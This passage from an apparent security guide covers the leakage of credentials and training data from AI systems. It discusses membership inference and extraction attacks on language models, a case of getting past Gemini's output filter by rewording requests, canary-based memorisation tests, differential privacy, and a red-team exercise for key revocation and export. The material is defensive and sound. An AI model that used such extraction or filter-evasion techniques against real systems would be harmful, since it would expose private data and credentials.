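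The team then checked whether the detectable examples were also extractable. Of the 1,000 texts that the test ranked as most likely to be training data, 713 were in the training set. An attacker would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest of these. Success at membership inference therefore doesn't imply that an attacker can recover the text, though this model had only 140 million parameters and a larger one might reveal more.

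A newer study, *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, October 2026), got similar scores on much larger models. It ran 18 tests on OLMo 2, a family of models with fully public training data and up to 32 billion parameters. The best tests averaged an AUC of 0.68. One of them, among the simplest, only adjusts the model's score for how well ordinary compression software can shrink the text. Curated maths problems were much easier to detect than other data.

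Shi and colleagues matched texts used in training with unused texts on features such as vocabulary and, where possible, date and quality. Removing this matching changed scores by up to 0.42. An older benchmark compared Wikipedia articles from before 2017 with articles from after 2023. *CheckMIABench* (2026) reports that, on that benchmark, a method that didn't use the model caught 94.7% of the training texts with 5% false alarms, far better than any real membership test. The method presumably recognised signs of the articles' age.

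Someone who offers a membership score as proof that a model was trained on their stolen data should therefore show that the comparison texts are of the same kind and date as the stolen data. Even then, an AUC of 0.68 is weak evidence about any single document.

### Removing duplicates and filtering answers

Removing duplicate documents before training reduces repetition and therefore memorisation. But if an agent printed the same key in eight otherwise different traces, all eight copies will remain. The developer has to search for the key itself, as a redactor does.

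Leaving out one source may not be enough either. Cooper and colleagues tested Microsoft's Phi 4 on a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, although the model hadn't been trained on whole copyrighted books. It reproduced only famous quotations in the book, including passages from the King James Bible, and had probably learned them from other sources.

An output filter checks each answer and blocks text that matches known training data or looks like a credential. Gemini's filter sometimes returned an empty answer when Ahmed and colleagues asked for more of a book, but they got further by adjusting their requests. A filter for common key formats is still worth having, because it takes few resources to run and few customers need a model to write out real keys. It will miss many passwords, as secret scanners do, and a thief who has the weights can run the model without it.

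Some companies keep a fine-tuned model private and release only synthetic data it generates. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, found that this gives significant protection. But they could still recover some training text by training a second model on the synthetic data and testing that model.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one example can affect the trained model. Let M be the training procedure, which includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ by one example. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

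Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Smaller ε and δ give stronger protection. To provide it, the developer calculates how each example would change the weights, shrinks any change above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total. The size limit keeps any single example from having much influence, and the noise hides most of the influence that remains.

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes an open language model with 1 billion parameters that Google trained from scratch using this method, with an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Including an example in the training data can therefore make any result at most about 7.4 (e²) times as likely, plus δ. If a model trained without a certain key had almost no chance of writing it, a model trained with the key would have a chance of at most about one in nine billion.

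This guarantee covers one privacy unit, a sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long document fills several sequences, and Google's training data could include the same document up to seven times. For a key in seven sequences, the factor of 7.4 becomes e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, and δ grows as well. This is a worst case, but it shows why duplicates still need to be removed when a model is trained with differential privacy. A company that wants to protect each customer should make the customer the unit, so that the guarantee covers everything that person wrote, but this requires more noise or more data.

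Google tested about a million training samples and detected no memorisation in VaultGemma, while every ordinary Gemma model showed some. But VaultGemma performed much worse than the ordinary Gemma 3 1B. It scored 39.1% against 61.0% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, and 11.2% against 39.8% on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. Gemma 3's newer training methods may explain some of the gap. Google compares VaultGemma's usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

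A company can apply differential privacy during fine-tuning alone. Google warns that this may create a false sense of security, because the original training data stays unprotected. But a company that fine-tunes someone else's open model on its customers' prompts most needs to protect those prompts. It could start with a much more capable model than VaultGemma and accept some loss of quality in fine-tuning.

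### Testing a fine-tuned model with planted strings

A company can measure memorisation by adding made-up secrets to its training data and trying to get them back. Researchers call these strings canaries, but unlike canary credentials they don't raise an alarm. Mitchell and colleagues tested this approach by fine-tuning a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. A company could adapt their method as follows:

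1. Write strings that resemble the private data. To test for leaked credentials, put random keys in the right format, which have never worked, into realistic prompts or traces. Mitchell and colleagues had the original model write unusual emails, so they didn't have to show it any private ones.
2. Divide the strings at random into a planted set and a held-out set. The held-out set shows how often the model would guess correctly without having seen a string. Mitchell and colleagues used 3,000 in each.
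3. Add the planted strings to the training data, with different groups repeated 1, 3, 10 and 30 times. In the main experiment, ten copies of each string made up 6.4% of the data. A company should use far fewer strings if it plans to release the model.
4. Fine-tune the model with the intended settings. Mitchell and colleagues recommend testing the same training run that produces the final model.
5. Give the model the text before each made-up secret and calculate p for the secret. Do the same for the held-out set, then convert p into a number of attempts. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a toolkit for such tests, includes this measure.
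6. Test for membership by subtracting the original model's log-probability for each string from the fine-tuned model's. If the planted strings score clearly higher than the held-out ones, the model reveals which data it was trained on.
7. Repeat the recovery test through the interface that customers use, with its filters and rate limits switched on.

Suppose p is below one in a billion for keys planted once, but 0.001 for keys planted ten times. A thief would then have a 90% chance of recovering a repeated key in 2,302 attempts. The company should search the real data for secrets that appear about ten times or more, and remove at least those before training again.

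The company's redactor may remove the planted keys before training. Keys planted before the redactor runs test the whole process, and keys planted afterwards test what the model does with secrets the redactor misses. The planted strings should also be hard to tell from real data, or ordinary data cleaning may remove them. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) checked this for artificial DNA sequences and found that simple features couldn't distinguish them from the training data.

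According to *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), strings planted early in training can give very different results from those planted late, so the company should spread them throughout. If the real training inputs contain secrets in plain view, the planted ones should be too.

If the model reproduces none of 300 planted strings, the true rate could still be 1%, because at that rate the test would still find none about 5% of the time. In a dataset with 100,000 credentials, a 1% rate would mean 1,000 credentials reproduced. Mitchell and colleagues also caution that low leakage in such a test is necessary but often not enough to consider a model private, since a better attack might recover more.

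If the model reproduces planted strings, the company should remove the real secrets from the data, fine-tune again from the original model and repeat the test. It should also revoke any real credentials that were in the data, because anyone with a copy of the first fine-tuned model can keep trying to extract them.

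## Choosing controls and testing them

Most companies can't introduce every control at once, so they have to decide which to introduce first. Past incidents are one guide, though most are only partly documented.

### Which controls would have helped

The table rates five controls against ten incidents. "Stop" means the control would probably have broken the attack chain, even if the thief kept what they had already taken. "Slow" means it would only have delayed the thief or left them with less. "Unknown" means nobody has published enough to tell.

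| Incident | Blocking publication | Revoking at first warning | Narrower scope | Network limits | Redacting stored data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's stolen traces, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Stop |
| Fireworks' customer secrets, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| Uber's licence records, 2026 | Unknown | No | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| LiteLLM's master key, 2026 | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop | No |
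| Railway's build credential, 2026 | No | Unknown | Slow | No | Slow |
| Zeabur's old tokens, 2026 | Unknown | Stop | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| Together AI's saved prompts, 2026 | Stop | Unknown | Unknown | Stop | Stop |
| Hugging Face's intrusion, 2026 | No | Slow | Slow | Slow | No |
| xAI's key to private models, 2025 | Stop | Slow | Slow | Stop | No |
| Lasso's Hugging Face tokens, 2023 | Stop | Slow | Slow | Stop | No |

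The marks are judgements made assuming that each control was available and worked as designed. Nobody has reported a theft in the last two cases, so those rows describe how each control would have affected a thief who found the credential.

Blocking publication and limiting networks would each have stopped the same four of the ten chains. A company that already has one therefore gains less from adding the other, although network limits also cover keys that the scanner misses. Redaction would have stopped only two chains, but one was the attack on Cursor, which none of the other four controls would clearly have stopped. A company with none of the five controls could reasonably start by blocking publication, which is usually cheap, and then redact its stored prompts and traces.

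The table probably makes blocking look more useful than it is. Security firms can search public code, so they find many keys there and few that were stolen from laptops. Narrow scope looks weaker than it is because it mostly reduces the loss instead of preventing it. If xAI's key had opened one private model instead of 60, the table would still show "slow".

Of the 50 entries, 17 are "unknown", and 11 of those are in the first three rows, mostly because Fireworks hasn't explained how the intruder got the company's internal credentials. The table has no column for egress limits because none of these companies has established that a thief copied model weights, so the incidents provide little evidence of how well such limits work.

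### Working out what to fix first

A company can also estimate how much each control would reduce its own risk. Suppose a key has leaked, and there is a 0.6 chance that it is still live when a thief tries it. A live key leads to a dataset with probability 0.3 and to model weights with probability 0.1, independently. The thief gets neither with probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, so the chance of losing at least one is

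0.6 × (1 − 0.63) = 0.222.

Faster revocation might halve the chance that the key is live, which would also halve the chance of a loss, to 0.111. Halving the chance that the dataset step succeeds would instead reduce the chance of a loss to 0.6 × (1 − 0.85 × 0.9) = 0.141. Faster revocation helps more because both routes require a live key, while better protection for the dataset doesn't protect the weights.

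A shared step isn't always the best place to start, though, because how much a control can reduce the risk matters as well as where it is. If the company could keep leaked keys away from the dataset completely, the chance of a loss would fall to 0.06, which is lower than if it halved the chance of the first step.

The sizes of the losses matter too. Suppose losing the dataset would cost $1 million and losing the weights $20 million.

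| Change | Chance of either loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.222 | $1.38 million |
| Halve the chance that the key is live | 0.111 | $0.69 million |
| Halve the dataset step | 0.141 | $1.29 million |
| Halve the weights step | 0.201 | $0.78 million |

Halving an attacker's chance of success at the weights step hardly changes the overall chance of a loss, but it cuts the expected loss by $600,000, nearly as much as halving the chance at the first step. If tighter limits on the weights cost $50,000 and faster revocation costs $300,000, the company should tighten the limits first. Faster revocation would still be worth the money, because it would then save another $390,000. Protecting the dataset would save only $90,000.

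That last figure holds only if the steps are independent, and they rarely are. The dataset may contain a credential for the weights, as Cursor's traces contained credentials for its workplace tools. Suppose a thief who has the dataset gets the weights with probability 0.5, while a thief without it still has a 0.1 chance. The chance of losing at least one is still 0.222, but the chance of losing the weights rises from 0.06 to 0.132. Halving the probability of the dataset step now saves about $810,000, nine times as much as before, because it also lowers the chance of losing the weights.

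Controls can also fail together. At LiteLLM, anyone with one owner's token could switch off both the approval rules and the restrictions on releases, so multiplying the two controls' probabilities of failure would have made the company look much safer than it was. Before multiplying the probabilities, a team should check whether one credential or person could defeat both controls.

Nobody knows these probabilities precisely, so it makes sense to try a low and a high value for each and see whether the order changes. If protecting the weights comes first in every case, the team doesn't need a better estimate. But if the order depends on how quickly staff revoke a key, the team can measure how long that takes.

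### An exercise with pass marks

The exercise has five tests. The company should authorise them in writing, and the testers should use dummy data so that a mistake doesn't cause a real leak. The staff who respond to alarms shouldn't know the date. The company can change the suggested time limits, but only before it sees the results.

| Test | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Try a planted canary credential | Someone who can act gets the alarm within five minutes and can tell which store it came from | No alarm, an unread alarm, or one that doesn't identify the store |
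| Misuse a working test key | Staff notice and revoke it within an hour of its first use | They take longer, or the tester has to tell them |
| Try the revoked key everywhere | Every service rejects the key and any session that began with it | Any service accepts either one |
| Export a dummy model | An approved export works, and an unapproved one stops before a sixteenth of the file has left | More gets out, or the approved export fails |
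| Cut off a vendor | All of the vendor's access ends within an hour, and essential services keep running | Some access remains, an essential service stops, or nobody has authority to act |

**Canary.** The tester looks through a store as a thief would, finds the canary and tries it from an outside machine. If the tester needs a hint to find it, the company should move it somewhere more obvious. A pass shows that the alarm works for that store, but not that staff would notice a thief using an ordinary key.

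To test detection and revocation, the tester needs a working key that opens only dummy files. The tester uses it from an unfamiliar network, lists the available models and downloads some of the files. The company records when the tester first used the key, when an alert reached a person, and when the key stopped working. It should also run the test on a weekend, because that is when the agents at Hugging Face were busiest.

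Railway's *Incident Report* (2026) gives times from a real attack for comparison. On 20 October an intruder broke out of a build job at 07:28 UTC and read a credential from the machine. An alert about unusual requests reached an engineer six and a half hours later, at 13:58, and Railway revoked the credential three and a half hours after that, at 17:28. By then the intruder had copied Railway's source code, which showed them how its systems worked. Railway didn't get them out until 09:24 the next day, and they had decrypted variables from up to 1.85% of customer workspaces, or about 100,000 workspaces. Railway believes the intruder wanted AI keys to sell to the transfer stations that distillers use.

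An hour would be a big improvement on that. It would also have been fast enough against the LiteLLM attacker, who by Martin's account took hours to start testing the stolen AWS credentials. But it is far too slow against thieves who try a key within ten seconds, so a company that passes this test also needs keys with narrow scopes.

**The old key is revoked everywhere.** The tester should try the old key on every service that might accept it, including those that were never supposed to. Railway intended its build credential only for completing builds, but the system that scheduled build tasks also accepted it, and the intruder used that system to read other customers' build histories.

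The tester also has to check why each request failed. A service may reject a valid key because the key lacks permission for that action, so the tester should use a request that worked before the revocation. Some services check a token only when a session starts, so the tester should open a session before revoking the token and check whether the session still works afterward. The tester should repeat these tests a day later, in case an automated job has restored the old key from a backup.

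**Bulk export.** The dummy model should be a file of random data as large as the real one, in the same store and with the same permissions. The test should send it to a machine that the company owns outside its network. The limit of a sixteenth comes from the compression that Brown and colleagues achieved on a small model. A sixteenth of a 140 GB model can leave over a fast connection in about a minute, so the company can pass only if the block is automatic.

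The tester should then repeat the export slowly, and again with the file split between several accounts, because a per-account limit may miss both. For a dummy adapter or a dataset that contains credentials, the control should pass only if no data gets out, since a thief can use even a small part of either. The test includes the approved export because staff will ask for exemptions from a control that blocks legitimate work, and a thief can use those exemptions too.

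**Vendor.** Vendor failures can come close together. Heaton counts six vendors that told customers about leaked secrets between 14 and 21 October 2026. At one of them, the database company PingCAP, someone had used stolen credentials to copy internal data over four weeks. David advises companies to practise cutting off a vendor quickly.

The team should first list the keys it has issued to the vendor, its own keys that the vendor stores, and the data the vendor holds. It should do this without the vendor's help, because a vendor in the middle of a breach may not answer. The team then revokes the keys, closes the connections and watches what breaks. A company that has never done this should begin in a test environment.

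Something usually breaks during an emergency response. Greig reports that Notion switched off its Insights feature when it left Fireworks. Cursor temporarily disabled services "well beyond what the evidence required", which disrupted some of its features. Both decisions were reasonable in an emergency, but a rehearsal lets a company decide in advance which features it can do without and who may switch them off.

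One good result isn't much evidence that a control works. A control that fails a quarter of the time will still pass three tests in a row 42% of the time. The company should repeat the exercise, vary the key and the store, and run it again after any large change to its systems.

### MITRE ATLAS as a checklist

The exercise covers only the attacks its designers thought of, but a public catalogue can help them find others. MITRE ATLAS (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, sorts techniques by the attacker's aim, which it calls a tactic. The July 2026 version has 16 tactics, including Credential Access, Exfiltration and Lateral Movement, which means going from one system to another. MITRE added Lateral Movement only in October 2025, and the tactic's description lists model registries, experiment trackers, notebooks and training pipelines as likely targets.

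A team can use ATLAS as a checklist by finding the techniques that fit each link on its reach map. For a key in a stored trace, those would be techniques for finding credentials, moving to the next system and copying files out. The team then looks up the mitigations listed for those techniques and writes down which ones it has, who is responsible for them and how it will test them.

ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), "feasible" means a technique has worked in a research or academic setting. "Realized", the highest grade, means attackers have used it in real incidents. A company short of time can start with the realized techniques. PromptRiskDB's *Exfiltration via Cyber Means*, an entry in a third-party copy of the catalogue, grades copying AI files out by ordinary hacking as "realized". The grade doesn't measure how often an attack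 happens or how much it costs the victim, so it can't replace the probabilities and losses in the worked example.

The ATLAS case studies are useful for planning an exercise. In one, researchers got into a private code repository at Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, in 2020 because a mistake in its settings let anyone register an account. The repository contained production credentials and keys to cloud storage that held 70,000 video samples. ATLAS sensibly concludes that AI systems need ordinary security measures first, such as least privilege, multifactor login and monitoring.

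The ATLAS catalogue changes quickly. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that it now has monthly releases, and that a recent phase of work with industry added more than 45 techniques and ten mitigations. A company that claims to have checked itself against ATLAS should therefore say which version it used. The same project has begun to produce ready-made attack simulations, but the first ones cover prompt injection against chatbots, so a team that wants to simulate a leaked key still has to write its own.

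### Official guidance

Government guidance is spread over several documents. In May 2025 the NSA, CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*, on protecting the data that AI systems learn from and use. It recommends classifying data, controlling access to it, encrypting it and deleting it securely, all of which help against a stolen key. Much of the rest covers measures against tampering, such as recording where data came from and signing approved changes. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, a 2024 guide from the NSA and its partners, advises keeping model weights in an isolated store. The most recent official source on query access is the American agencies' 2026 advisory on distillation.

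A company that already follows NIST's standards doesn't need a separate list of controls for AI. MITRE's *SAFEAI Full Report* describes a way to assess AI systems that combines those standards with the threats in ATLAS.

### What a checklist leaves unmeasured

A tick on a checklist shows that a control exists, but not how well it works. For example, PromptRiskDB lists access control on stored models and data as a defence against attackers finding, collecting and copying out AI files. Nearly every company has some access control. LiteLLM had some too, but still gave an experimental tool its owner's token.

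Feffer (2026), in *Beyond the Heatmap*, describes the same problem in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. Security teams often colour a technique green once they have a detection rule for it, even if the rule catches only one way of carrying it out. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Published Projects* proposes two better measures. Implementation coverage is the number of ways of carrying out a technique that a rule can observe, and detection quality is how robust and precise the rule's signals are.

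The same measures would work for stolen weights. A thief might download the files directly, restore them from a backup, or leak them slowly through the model's answers. A company with an alarm on direct downloads could mark the technique as covered while detecting only one of these three methods. *Blog Posts*, from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, summarises a study of 144 real detection rules that use Windows security logs. The study similarly found that matching the rules to ATT&CK techniques didn't show how deep or how good the coverage was.

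Some entries in catalogues of defences contain little or nothing. MITRE's D3FEND, for example, includes the ATLAS technique for stealing information through a model's query interface but lists nothing under it yet. A team that relied on D3FEND alone could easily overlook query-based extraction.

Following one recommendation can also create a need for another. ATLAS advises companies to log the intermediate steps of their AI agents, including data access and tool use. These logs are useful for investigating an attack, but they are agent traces, the kind of data that gave Cursor's attacker a way in. A company that follows only the logging advice may end up storing more working keys than before. A separate ATLAS entry recommends detecting and redacting credentials in prompts and tool outputs.

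A company can't learn from any of these lists what its keys can access, how many secrets its redactor misses or how long its staff take to revoke a credential. The lists would be more useful if each item included the date and result of its last test. After its August breach, Zeabur could have ticked "replace credentials" in good faith, although it had missed its administrator tokens. With an entry such as "tried all 40 old tokens, 37 were rejected", staff would have known to look for the three that still worked.
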